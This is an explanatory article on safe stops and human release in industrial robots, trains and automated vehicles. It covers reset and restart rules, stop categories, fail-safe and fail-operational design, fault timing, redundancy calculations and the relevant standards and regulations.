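# Safe stops and human release in automated vehicles, trains and industrial robots

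## What a safe stop and a release are

A safe stop puts a machine that can no longer work safely into a state where it does little harm, and keeps it there. A release is the decision to let the machine move again. Industrial robots, trains and automated road vehicles all depend on both, although engineers in the three fields work under different laws and use different terms. The subject is fairly new on public roads because, until driverless vehicles appeared, a driver in the car decided when to drive on after a stop.

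Stopping and restarting a machine involves six steps. First, a trigger occurs, such as a fault, an opened guard or a person in the way. The machine then stops and enters a held state, in which it stays still even if the trigger goes away. A person or a system checks whether it would be safe to move. If so, a release ends the hold, and a restart sets the machine moving. Designers can combine the last few steps into one button press or leave them to software.

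A robot cell is an industrial robot with a fence round it. Suppose a part jams and a worker opens the gate to free it. A switch on the gate signals the opening, and the control system stops the arm. This is a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers automatically, whereas a person has to trigger an emergency stop. The arm stays still while the worker is inside. The worker then leaves, closes the gate, checks through the fence that the cell is empty, and presses a reset button. The robot stays still after the reset and resumes work only when the worker presses start.

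A train needs a movement authority, which is the signalling system's permission to run to a stated point. A red signal marks that point. If a driver passes the signal, equipment on many railways detects this and applies the brakes automatically. The train may now be standing on track that another train is about to use. The driver reports to the signaller, who directs traffic on that stretch of line. The signaller checks where other trains are and how the points (the movable rails at a junction) are set. The driver moves off only after the signaller has made these checks and given permission to proceed.

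A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do any of this. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. If the taxi loses its forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, the ADS has to notice the loss and bring the car to a stop. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the state it ends in a minimal risk condition. Where the car should stop depends on the road and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, gives two examples. A vehicle with a minor sensor fault on a highway may steer to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. The taxi then waits. A remote operator watching through its cameras may approve a proposal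 to drive on, or a technician may come and drive it away. If the rules and the design allow it, the ADS may also carry on by itself once it finds that the fault has passed.

The person who checks has different information in each case. The worker can see the cell. The signaller reads indications on a panel and listens to the driver. The remote operator sees what the taxi's remaining sensors send shortly after another sensor has failed.

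### Safe state, reset, restart and human release

A system is in a safe state when the risk of harm is acceptably low, whether or not the system still does its job. The usual choice is standstill, but a stationary system can still be dangerous. For example, a robot that loses power halfway through a lift stops moving but may drop its load. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, therefore requires that no moving part of a machine, and no piece the machine holds, can fall or fly out when the power or the network connection fails. Other systems cannot reach a safe standstill and must keep working through a fault, which engineers call fail-operational design.

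A reset cancels a stop command and permits a restart but does not itself cause movement. A restart is the separate command or event that sets the system moving again. In a controller with three states, locked, ready and running, a reset changes the state from locked to ready, and a restart changes it from ready to running. Pressing start while the controller is locked has no effect, and after a reset the machine stays still until there is a restart.

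The Machinery Regulation makes this separation a legal requirement for emergency stops: disengaging the device "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has a similar requirement for manual resets. The documentation of PLCnext, an industrial control platform, lists the conditions for such a reset: all safety functions must be working, the reset must come from a separate device that a person deliberately operates by hand, and the reset itself must not cause any action or danger.

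Keeping a machine stopped also takes some engineering. ISO 14118, a standard on unexpected start-up, has a section on measures that maintain a stop command (ISO, 2017). Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends with the energy supply to the motors cut off. If the motors must stay energised during the stop, the stop must be monitored throughout. A machine also must not start unexpectedly when power returns.

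Before a start, the operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. Where neither is feasible, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. *Let's Get Practical*, a paper from the automation equipment maker Omron, quotes a standard with a similar rule, that the operator should have a clear view of the safeguarded space from the start and reset controls.

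Human release is a person's decision, communicated to a stopped system, that it may move again. It is a judgement about the surroundings, whereas a reset is an operation on the controls. In the robot cell, one button press both gives the release and resets the controls. On the railway, different people often do these. The driver may have to reset the braking equipment in the cab, while the signaller gives permission to move.

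A release does not always need a person. The Machinery Regulation generally allows a machine to start, or to restart after a stoppage of any cause, only when somebody deliberately operates a control. But a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention "provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation". For example, a packaging line that pauses because it has run out of cartons could resume when more arrive. The designer has to establish in advance that nobody will be in the danger zone during such a restart.

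### Hazard, risk and functional safety

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a moving robot arm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard on safety-related control systems. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system still carries some risk. How much risk is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values.

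Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. The gate switch on a robot's safety fence is an example, because it protects people only if the switch, the controller and the brakes all respond. The fence itself is a physical barrier and needs no such response. VDE Verlag, which publishes a handbook on the subject, describes two acceptable outcomes when something inside the system breaks: the system continues to perform its safety task, or it enters a safe state that its designers defined beforehand.

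Engineers express the task as safety functions. For each one, they state what has to happen (if the gate opens, the arm stops) and how dependably. IEC 61508 grades dependability in four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In an example from the IEC overview, an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe.

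Such figures are based on the assumption that somebody specified the right function. The overview also summarises a study, published by HSE Books in Britain, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and on machinery. Specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent for design and implementation. The sample is small and contains no automated vehicles, so the percentages cannot be applied to those vehicles. The same type of error can still occur in them, because a stop can work as its designers intended and be wrong for the situation.

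### Automated driving systems and their limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides the work of an ADS into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions are the continual small corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, including immediate reactions to avoid a crash. Tactical functions cover perceiving the surroundings and planning manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake and at what speed. Under the new United Nations rules, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

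An ADS has to meet that standard only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which it is designed. The domain can be very narrow. In automated valet parking, which the 2026 regulation covers, a car drives itself around a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. Leaving the domain can be a reason to stop, just as a fault can. If a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its domain, the regulation allows it to continue its trip as soon as the system confirms that it is still inside.

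### Stopping, standing safely and leaving

Whether a system can stop, whether its stopped position is safe, and who may end the stop are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. People often confuse them.

Whether the system can stop is largely a question about brakes, power, sensors and software, and functional safety supplies the methods for answering it.

Whether the stopped position is safe depends on what surrounds the machine. The designers of a robot cell know the surroundings, because they built them. A taxi with perfect brakes may come to rest on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine. BSI's definition of the minimal risk condition is modest on this point. It describes a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches "in order to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss", and a reduced risk can still be a high one. The rule-makers have left a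 gap here. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal of April 2026 from the engineering society SAE, concerned the reports that manufacturers must file under the draft UN rules. Its rationale notes that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached the required condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place either. (The UN draft speaks of a "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment of May 2026, put that phrase into one of its tables in place of "minimal risk manoeuvre".)

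European rules on who may end a stop, and under what conditions, differ between machines. Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote supervisor may restart autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless transporter in a factory, only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. Under the valet-parking rules, a car can leave the minimal risk condition when it is switched to manual mode and a driver drives it.

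### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. But according to the IEC, safety regulators use international standards as the basis of what is reasonable, or "accepted good practice". In the European Union, standards also have a formal link to the law. EUROGIP and ETUI's *Machinery from the Directive to the new Regulation* (2023) places this link in Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation, "Presumption of conformity". Authorities presume that a machine built to a recognised European standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. A manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard has to prove that the machine meets those requirements without the benefit of this presumption.

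The legal requirements themselves are binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from January 2027, calls them "mandatory provisions". It covers industrial robots but not trains or ordinary motor vehicles, except for machinery mounted on them.

Much of the authority over trains is national. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration issues binding regulations for railways. Each European Union member state has a safety authority that supervises railway companies, and European specifications for signalling and operation are also binding. Standards also play a part, and the IEC lists railway signalling among the typical applications of the approach in IEC 61508.

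The European Union has had binding rules for approving driverless road vehicle designs since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. An amendment in March 2026 made it possible to lift that limit, starting with valet parking.

The main body worldwide is WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June 2026 that WP.29 had adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving and that they would take effect in about a month. The treaty procedure takes longer. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to a 1958 agreement six months to object to the draft, which is to become UN Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more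 than one-fifth of them object. It binds nobody until the end of January 2027, and after that it will bind only parties that have neither objected nor given notice that they will not apply it. The European Commission (2025) explains that European vehicle approval incorporates regulations made under this agreement, so the text may in time become part of European law.

GlobalAutoRegs lists a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. China and the United States are preparing to do so, according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). China described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, and the United States announced that it would put the draft out for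 public comment. According to the same reports, both UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

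## Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Engineers decide in advance what a machine will do when one of its parts breaks. They usually design a factory machine to stop, but a car on a motorway has to keep steering and braking for some time before it can stand still. Engineers have used the names for these designs loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and found that many publications used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, did not define them either. The published definitions differed. Some required a fail-operational system to continue its normal work after a fault, while others required it only to keep enough working to reach a safe stop.

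### Definitions

Stolte and colleagues classify a system by whether it has a fault, whether it can stay in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and how well it does so compared with its nominal performance. Nominal performance is what the system should deliver when nothing is broken.

| Class | Fault present | Safe state | Specified function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
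| Operational | No | Yes | Continues | At least nominal |
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Continues | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Continues | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | Ceases | None |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Either | Any |

The paper also expresses this in symbols. Let f be a combination of faults. The operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but doesn't provide its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. Fail-safe means o(f) = 0, and fail-unsafe means o(f) = −1. When o(f) = 1, the system is fail-operational if its available performance is at least nominal, and fail-degraded if it is lower. A combustion engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded.

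A system's class depends on which faults occur. A brake that is fail-safe when a hose bursts can be fail-unsafe if a valve also sticks. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a claim based on that assumption does not cover two simultaneous faults. To call a whole system fail-safe without qualification, an engineer would have to know every possible combination of faults, which the paper describes as "challenging to say the least".

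The definitions contain no time limit. In practice, engineers also call a system fail-operational if it keeps its full function for a limited time after a fault. A designer who promises fail-operational steering should therefore say how long full steering will last after a fault.

The related term fail-silent usually describes a component that produces no output after a fault. A silent controller sends no wrong commands, so a backup can take over without interference. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their taxonomy because other authors do not clearly distinguish it from fail-safe. They also point out that when a component should always be active, its sudden silence is itself information.

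Two textbooks in the paper's survey, one by Reif and one by Schäuffele and Zurawka, add that a fail-safe system must hold its safe state and leave it only after a further measure, such as an external reset. The paper's taxonomy does not include this condition. It was derived from earlier definitions and had not yet been validated in the development of a production system. The paper also acknowledges that the faults of a complex machine may not divide neatly into a list.

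### An air brake, a robot arm and a car's steering

A train's air brakes go on when the brake pipe loses pressure. This pipe is filled with compressed air and runs the length of the train, and each vehicle carries its own air reservoir. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each vehicle lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the air escapes and every vehicle brakes automatically. The train can no longer run, but it stops, so it is fail-safe for these faults.

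Other faults can defeat the same brake. If somebody leaves a valve halfway along the pipe closed, the vehicles behind it keep their pressure when the driver brakes, so their brakes stay off. Air also leaks out of the brake cylinders over time, so a parked train needs a mechanical brake to hold it.

A robot arm that holds a load against gravity needs continuous torque in its joints. If its drives are fail-silent and switch off, the arm sinks or falls. Manufacturers therefore fit brakes that an electric current holds open. When the power fails, springs close the brakes, and the arm stops working but holds its position, which makes it fail-safe for a loss of power. The brakes take a moment to close, and a freely falling load drops about 5 cm in a tenth of a second, although gears and friction slow a real joint. The gripper needs a similar precaution, because a vacuum gripper that loses suction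 drops the load even if the arm is still. Designers also choose whether the motors keep their power while the arm slows down, and robot standards sort stops into categories on that basis.

In an ordinary car, the motor that assists the steering can switch itself off after a fault. The steering wheel still turns the front wheels through a steel shaft, but the driver has to pull harder. The motor is fail-silent, and the steering as a whole is fail-degraded. In an automated car with nobody at the wheel, if the only steering motor switches off, the car cannot steer, which is fail-unsafe at motorway speed.

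Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steer-by-wire system, which has no mechanical link to a steering wheel. Two motors, A and B, act on the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, it goes into a torque-free state so that it does not resist motor B. If B alone can supply all the torque the steering needs, the steering is fail-operational. With only 60 per cent of that torque, the steering is fail-degraded if that is enough to drive safely and fail-unsafe if it is not. Motor A responds in the same way in all these cases, so classifying the steering requires knowing how much torque B can supply.

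### Standing still on a track, in a cell and in a lane

A train travelling at 130 km/h takes about 36 seconds and 650 metres to stop, assuming it brakes at 1 m/s². The rails steer it, so it needs only its brakes. The signalling then keeps other trains out of the occupied stretch, provided that the equipment still detects the stopped train, which it failed to do at Wenzhou, China, in 2011. A robot is bolted to the floor behind a fence that keeps people away, and it can stand still for days with no loss except production. In both cases, the people who built the installation control what can come near the stopped machine.

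When a car stops in a traffic lane, the drivers behind have to notice and react in time. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers. In it, a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line while another car followed it. The researchers varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and they judged the straight-line stop unsafe under their assumptions. The evidence is limited to a simulation and a conceptual risk assessment, with no crash data.

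Brettin and colleagues also describe a case in which no part of the vehicle can stop it properly. An ADS reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and requests help from a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS may not be able to stop it properly either because it was not designed for these surroundings. The car might brake at full force and cause a rear-end crash, or it might hit a construction worker. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself.

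### The time a fault leaves

A fault rarely causes harm at once. Under ISO 26262, engineers work out how long they have before it does, using these intervals:

- The fault tolerant time interval runs from the occurrence of a fault to the earliest hazardous event that could follow if no safety mechanism acted.
- The fault detection time interval runs from the occurrence of the fault to its detection.
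- The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system has reached a safe state or, failing that, emergency operation.

The fault handling time interval is the time taken to detect a fault and react to it. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that this must be shorter than the fault tolerant interval. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), a paper on processors for spacecraft, instead treats the fault tolerant interval as the total time for detection, reaction and the return to a safe state, so readers comparing figures should check what each one includes.

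A rough calculation shows how short the interval can be for steering. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side. At 130 km/h it covers 36.1 metres per second. If the steering fails while the car points one degree off the lane's direction, the car drifts sideways at about 0.63 metres per second and crosses the line after about 1.3 seconds. On a bend it may have less time.

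Suppose the electronics detect the fault in 0.05 seconds and a second steering motor takes over after another 0.1 seconds. The fault handling interval is 0.15 seconds, well inside the 1.3 seconds available. But the car is still doing 130 km/h and has lost its backup, so it isn't in a safe state yet.

Emergency operation is the mode that keeps the vehicle safe after it reacts to a fault and until it reaches a safe state. The emergency operation tolerant time interval is how long the vehicle can stay in this mode without unreasonable risk. ISO (2018) discusses it together with the fault tolerant interval, which is much shorter, in Part 10 of the standard. The backup must take over within the fault tolerant interval and then keep working until the vehicle has stopped. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) also treats fallback operation as limited in both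 time and functions.

The layout of a car's electronics affects these intervals. When many small computers each do part of a job, delays add up along the chain. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that a central computer can shorten the delays but also creates a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown alone disables the function. Designers need redundant hardware or software to compensate.

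### Nineteen seconds at 130 km/h

Consider an automated car on a motorway at 130 km/h with a person in the driver's seat. One of its two steering channels fails, and the ADS asks the person to take over. It waits 10 seconds, gets no response, and brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s². The calculation is as follows:

- Waiting: 36.1 m/s × 10 s = 361 metres.
- Braking time: 36.1 ÷ 4 = 9.0 seconds.
- Braking distance: 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres.
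- Total: about 19 seconds and 520 metres.

The car needs working steering and brakes throughout this time. A driverless taxi doesn't have to wait for a driver to take over, but it still needs 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop in its lane, and more if it has to reach the hard shoulder.

Braking harder would shorten the stop. At 8 m/s², roughly what a car can manage on a dry road, stopping takes 4.5 seconds and 81 metres. That is still several times the 1.3 seconds in which a car without steering could leave its lane, and braking this hard endangers the car behind. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap between the cars shrinks by about 14 metres when the first car brakes at 4 m/s², and by about 81 metres when it brakes at 8 m/s². Drivers who keep a two-second distance at this speed have a gap of 72 metres, so they would crash in the second case.

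The gentler stop also makes the backup brakes easier to design, because they have to deliver only about half the braking that the full system can on a dry road. A fail-degraded braking system can therefore be enough for this manoeuvre.

Driving to an exit 5 kilometres away at 80 km/h takes nearly four minutes, about twelve times as long as the 19-second stop described above. If the remaining steering channel is equally likely to fail in any second, the risk of losing it before the car stops is about twelve times as high. The designer has to weigh this added risk against the danger of standing in a lane with traffic approaching from behind.

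### One, two or three channels

A channel is a complete path from sensing to decision to command. Suppose each channel monitors for a condition that requires a stop, such as an obstacle or an overheated motor, and signals either "go" or "stop". The following figures are invented for the example. On each trip, a channel has a 0.001 chance of having an undetected dangerous fault, which would make it signal "go" when it should signal "stop", and a 0.01 chance of signaling "stop" when no stop is needed. Assume that the channels fail independently.

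With one channel, the chances are simply 0.001 and 0.01.

With two channels, the machine stops if either signals "stop". It misses a necessary stop only when both have a dangerous fault, which has a chance of 0.001² = 0.000001. But either channel can now cause a false stop, so the chance of one is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.

In two-out-of-three voting, the machine does what at least two of three channels signal. If each channel has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³. This is 0.000002998 for dangerous faults, where p is 0.001, and 0.000298 for false stops, where p is 0.01.

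| Design | Trips without protection, per million | False stops, per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Two channels, stop on disagreement | 1 | 19,900 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 298 |

The two-channel design misses the fewest necessary stops. It suits a fenced robot, because a false stop there only interrupts production. Three-channel voting misses three times as many necessary stops but makes about one sixty-seventh as many false ones. The extra channel can be worth its cost in a vehicle, because a false stop in a traffic lane is itself dangerous.

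If one steering computer commands two degrees to the left and the other commands two degrees to the right, the mismatch reveals a fault but not which computer is wrong. A two-channel design that responds by shutting down both channels leaves the vehicle without steering. With three computers, the two that still agree can keep steering. If those two later disagree, the same problem returns, so the vehicle should start coming to a stop after the first fault.

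A system with two channels can also keep operating after a fault if each channel checks itself. A computer that detects its own fault can stop sending output and leave the other in control. Another option is to repeat the calculation, but *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* notes that the recovery time can then depend on how long the program runs and how far it had got when the fault occurred. This matters for steering, because a command that arrives too late may be no better than a wrong one.

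The component that counts the votes or switches between channels can also fail. ISO 26262 grades the integrity that a safety goal needs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. In the design that *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* examines, the fallback channel meets level B, while the channel-selection logic must meet level D. The stricter level makes sense because a working fallback channel doesn't help if the logic keeps using the failed one. The logic must also complete every switch-over within the fault tolerant interval.

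### Shared causes

The calculations above multiplied probabilities, which is correct only if the channels fail independently. Two steering computers on the same power cable both stop when the cable breaks. Two copies of the same program can make the same mistake at the same moment, in which case comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error and the machine keeps moving. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

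A simple way to include them is to assume that some fraction of each channel's faults, say 5 per cent, has a cause that affects every channel. The 0.001 chance of a dangerous fault then splits into 0.00005 shared and 0.00095 independent. With two channels, the chance of missing a necessary stop is about 0.00005 + 0.00095² = 0.000051, roughly 51 times the earlier result. With two-out-of-three voting it is about 0.000053. In both designs nearly all the remaining danger comes from the shared cause, which the third channel does not reduce.

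If the same fraction applies to false stops, the two-channel design still has about 19,400 of them per million trips, and the voting design's rate rises from 298 to about 770.

Even if only one dangerous fault in a thousand has a shared cause, the two-channel design misses twice as many necessary stops as it would if the channels failed independently. Adding more identical channels soon stops helping. It is more useful to separate the channels' cables and power supplies, or to build the channels from different hardware and software.

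Engineers look for shared causes of failure by looking for shared resources. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) divides a vehicle's electronics into fault-containment regions, which are sets of subsystems that share a resource and that a single fault can affect. If the faulty region or a receiving region detects the fault, the system can isolate the faulty region so that it does no further harm. If neither detects it, the faulty region may behave in any way, and nobody can guarantee that the system will work correctly. The paper assumes that detection is good enough and that isolation takes no time, both of which the designer of a real steering system would have to prove.

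When ISO (2018) revised ISO 26262, it added guidance on dependent failure analysis, which is used to find such links between channels. Some links are hard to see on a wiring diagram. Fog can degrade cameras and lidars at the same time, and a mechanic can make the same mistake on both channels during one service. An error in the specification affects every channel built to it, and specification was the most common primary cause in the British study of control-system incidents that the IEC summarises.

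### Redundancy in current vehicles

Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes the Hyundai-backed robotaxi company's version of the electric IONIQ 5. The car has redundant braking, steering, steering-angle sensing and power supply. Redundant controller units have their own power and communication paths. An emergency braking system with dedicated sensors and control hardware runs alongside the main driving software, which gives some protection against an error in that software. The car uses cameras, radar and lidar so that a weakness of one sensor type does not affect them all.

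The car continuously monitors its safety-critical components. If a reading deviates too far, the car generates a fault code, which the ADS evaluates. When necessary, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and moving to a safe place. If the Hyundai platform loses contact with the control unit that links it to the ADS, it reports the loss and the car performs the manoeuvre. The design also detects the loss of the redundant communications and triggers braking. This braking resembles the straight-line stop that Brettin and colleagues warn about, but a car that can't receive steering commands has few better options.

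Motional says these systems support fail-safe and, "where appropriate", fail-operational performance. The company does not specify which functions continue after a fault or for how long, and it gives no detection or reaction times, so an outsider can't check whether the car would still be able to steer and brake for the 19 seconds in the example above.

Volvo Trucks' *Inside the future of freight* describes in more detail how the VNL Autonomous, a motorway truck for the United States, separates its channels. Independent channels, each with its own power source, send the braking commands. The truck also has two complete steering systems with independent power, so it can continue or stop safely if one fails. Volvo places the two power sources in different parts of the vehicle, which reduces the chance that one impact or fire destroys both. The brake and hazard lights are only partly duplicated.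 Volvo's page describes early freight runs in Texas with a safety driver on board, so at that stage a person could still take over if these systems failed.

A backup that does not use the front steering can protect against a fault that disables both steering channels. Mercedes-Benz offers steer-by-wire with two signal paths in its EQS saloon, a car for human drivers (Vehicle Dynamics International, *Mercedes-Benz introduces steer-by-wire on updated EQS*, 2026). According to Mercedes-Benz, the car can still control its direction after a complete failure of the system by steering the rear axle and braking individual wheels. This backup works on different principles from the front steering, so fewer faults are likely to affect both.

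iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* lists requirements for minimum steering performance after a first fault, with redundant control paths and power supplies. The standard applies only while a driver physically controls the steering wheel, so it does not cover automated steering.

Auto Innovations reports that the brake manufacturer Knorr-Bremse has developed a system with a second, completely independent path, which takes over if the primary brakes fail and keeps the anti-lock function. The vehicle can then make an emergency stop or complete its trip with reduced functions. Completing the trip would make the vehicle fail-degraded, but it would have to drive for minutes or hours on its remaining brake path.

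Manufacturers can test a design by deliberately creating faults. Zoox (2026), whose robotaxi has no conventional driver's controls, first uses fault trees to check how well redundancy and on-board monitors cover single-point faults. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of steering, and traces the combinations of faults that could cause it. Zoox then injects faults in tests that connect its software or hardware to a simulation, and it tests whole vehicles on a closed course. In an earlier brochure, Zoox (2025) stated that the battery and powertrain have no single point of failure and that the steering always has a backup. Neither document gives the results of the fault tests.

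Redundant systems bring these vehicles to a stop, and the designers then have to decide what must happen before automated driving can resume. After a significant fault, Motional's car is supposed to stay in a safe state and prevent further automated driving until the appropriate review and clearance are complete.

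## Ways of stopping a robot or machine

A motor with power can slow a robot arm and hold it still, but it can also move the arm when nobody expects it. Designers therefore have to decide at what point in a stop the motors lose their power. IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0: the control system cuts the power to the motors at once.
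- Category 1: the motors brake the machine to a standstill and then lose power.
- Category 2: the motors brake the machine and keep their power afterwards.

Stop category numbers do not rank the stops by safety. They are also unrelated to the categories in ISO 13849-1, where "Category 3" means a controller design in which no single fault disables the safety function. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, warns its customers not to confuse the two kinds of category.

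### Category 0: power off at once

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop because the motors no longer guide the motion. On a robot arm, the joint brakes must stop the arm instead. *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, from a Doosan Robotics robot manual, describes a stop that uses "safe torque off" to cut motor power to all joints and "safe brake control" to operate the brakes.

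Each joint then slows at its own rate, so the tool can leave its programmed path. Suppose the shoulder and elbow joints are turning together to move the tool in a straight line past a steel fixture. If the elbow stops after 0.1 seconds and the shoulder after 0.3 seconds, the tool swings outwards in an arc and may hit the fixture.

Cutting the power is not always the quickest way to stop a machine, because a machine without brakes coasts. A heavy grinding disc might coast for 20 seconds after losing power, although its motor could stop it in two. Schneider Electric warns users of its drives to keep everybody out of the area until the machine has finished coasting. A vertical axis without a brake can also drop under gravity, even after the compressed air supply has safely shut down, according to the sensor manufacturer Leuze.

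Designers choose category 0 when they cannot rely on the controller or the drives to brake the machine, for example after a fault in the control system. It also suits simple machines that stop almost immediately without power. On a large robot, frequent category 0 stops at full speed wear out the brakes, which are meant mainly to hold a stationary arm.

### Category 1: brake, then power off

In a category 1 stop, a Universal Robots arm continues along its programmed path while it slows down, and it loses power as soon as it stops. This is useful when a sudden loss of guidance would cause damage, such as when a welding gun is deep inside a car body or a gripper is carrying a large sheet of glass.

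ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a category 1 stop on the company's IRC5 robot controller, in which the motors brake the arm and the controller removes the power after about one second. An arm that stops in 0.4 seconds would still have power for about another 0.6 seconds. If the arm were still moving when the power went off, its mechanical brakes would have to finish the stop. Category 1 is the default setting for the controller's "automatic stop", an input for safeguards that works only in automatic mode.

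The weakness of category 1 is that it relies on the drives and software for braking. Schneider Electric cautions that the controlled braking in its own category 1 stop is not safety-relevant, so users can't rely on it as they would on a safety function. If the braking failed completely and the power stayed on for a second, a tool moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 1.5 metres before the brakes closed. Some drives monitor the deceleration and cut the power early if the machine is not slowing as planned.

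### Category 2: brake, and keep the power on

After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm in position, and the safety-related part of the controller checks that it stays there. The arm can resume quickly from where it stopped, and the stop does not wear the brakes. Designers choose this category for short, frequent interruptions, such as a worker placing a new part in a fixture every minute.

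Because the motors still have power, a fault can set the arm moving. The monitoring then has to detect the movement and cut the power. If a faulty drive accelerates the arm at 5 m/s² and the power goes off 0.1 seconds later, the arm has moved 2.5 cm and is travelling at 0.5 m/s when the brakes begin to close. This movement may be tolerable for somebody standing next to the arm but not for somebody with a hand between the gripper and the fixture. For repairs inside the cell, workers should disconnect the energy supply.

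Manufacturers label these stops differently. Schneider Electric uses "Safe Stop 1", or SS1, for category 1. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes the company's category 2 stops as either SS1 or SS2. Anyone who combines equipment from several makers should check each manual to see what happens to the motor power.

### Emergency stop, protective stop and monitored standstill

Stop categories describe what happens to a machine's power when it stops. Emergency stops and protective stops differ in trigger and purpose, and either can use more than one category.

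The rules for robots are in ISO 10218, whose two parts appeared in new editions in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as the manufacturer delivers it. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application or cell, including tools, workpieces and safeguards. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, reports that both parts have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026. A robot built to them is therefore presumed to conform to EU machinery law, which for now is the 2006 machinery directive.

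An emergency stop takes a single action, usually pressing a red button. ISO 13850, the standard for this function, allows category 0 or category 1. In its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the choice depends on the risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable because the motors would still have power before anyone has examined the situation. The machine's instructions must tell users to inspect it before resetting it.

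When a light curtain or a gate switch triggers a protective stop, the robot stops moving but keeps its program logic, which makes it easier to restart. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for data exchange between machines, takes this definition from an earlier edition of ISO 10218. A protective stop can leave the motors energised. The European edition of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) matches its clause on protective stops to the "operational stop", machinery law's term for a monitored stop under power.

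The 2025 editions also require a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example. According to IBF Solutions, this stop should bring the robot to rest without releasing the load, and the committee hopes it will discourage workers from using the emergency stop for routine stops.

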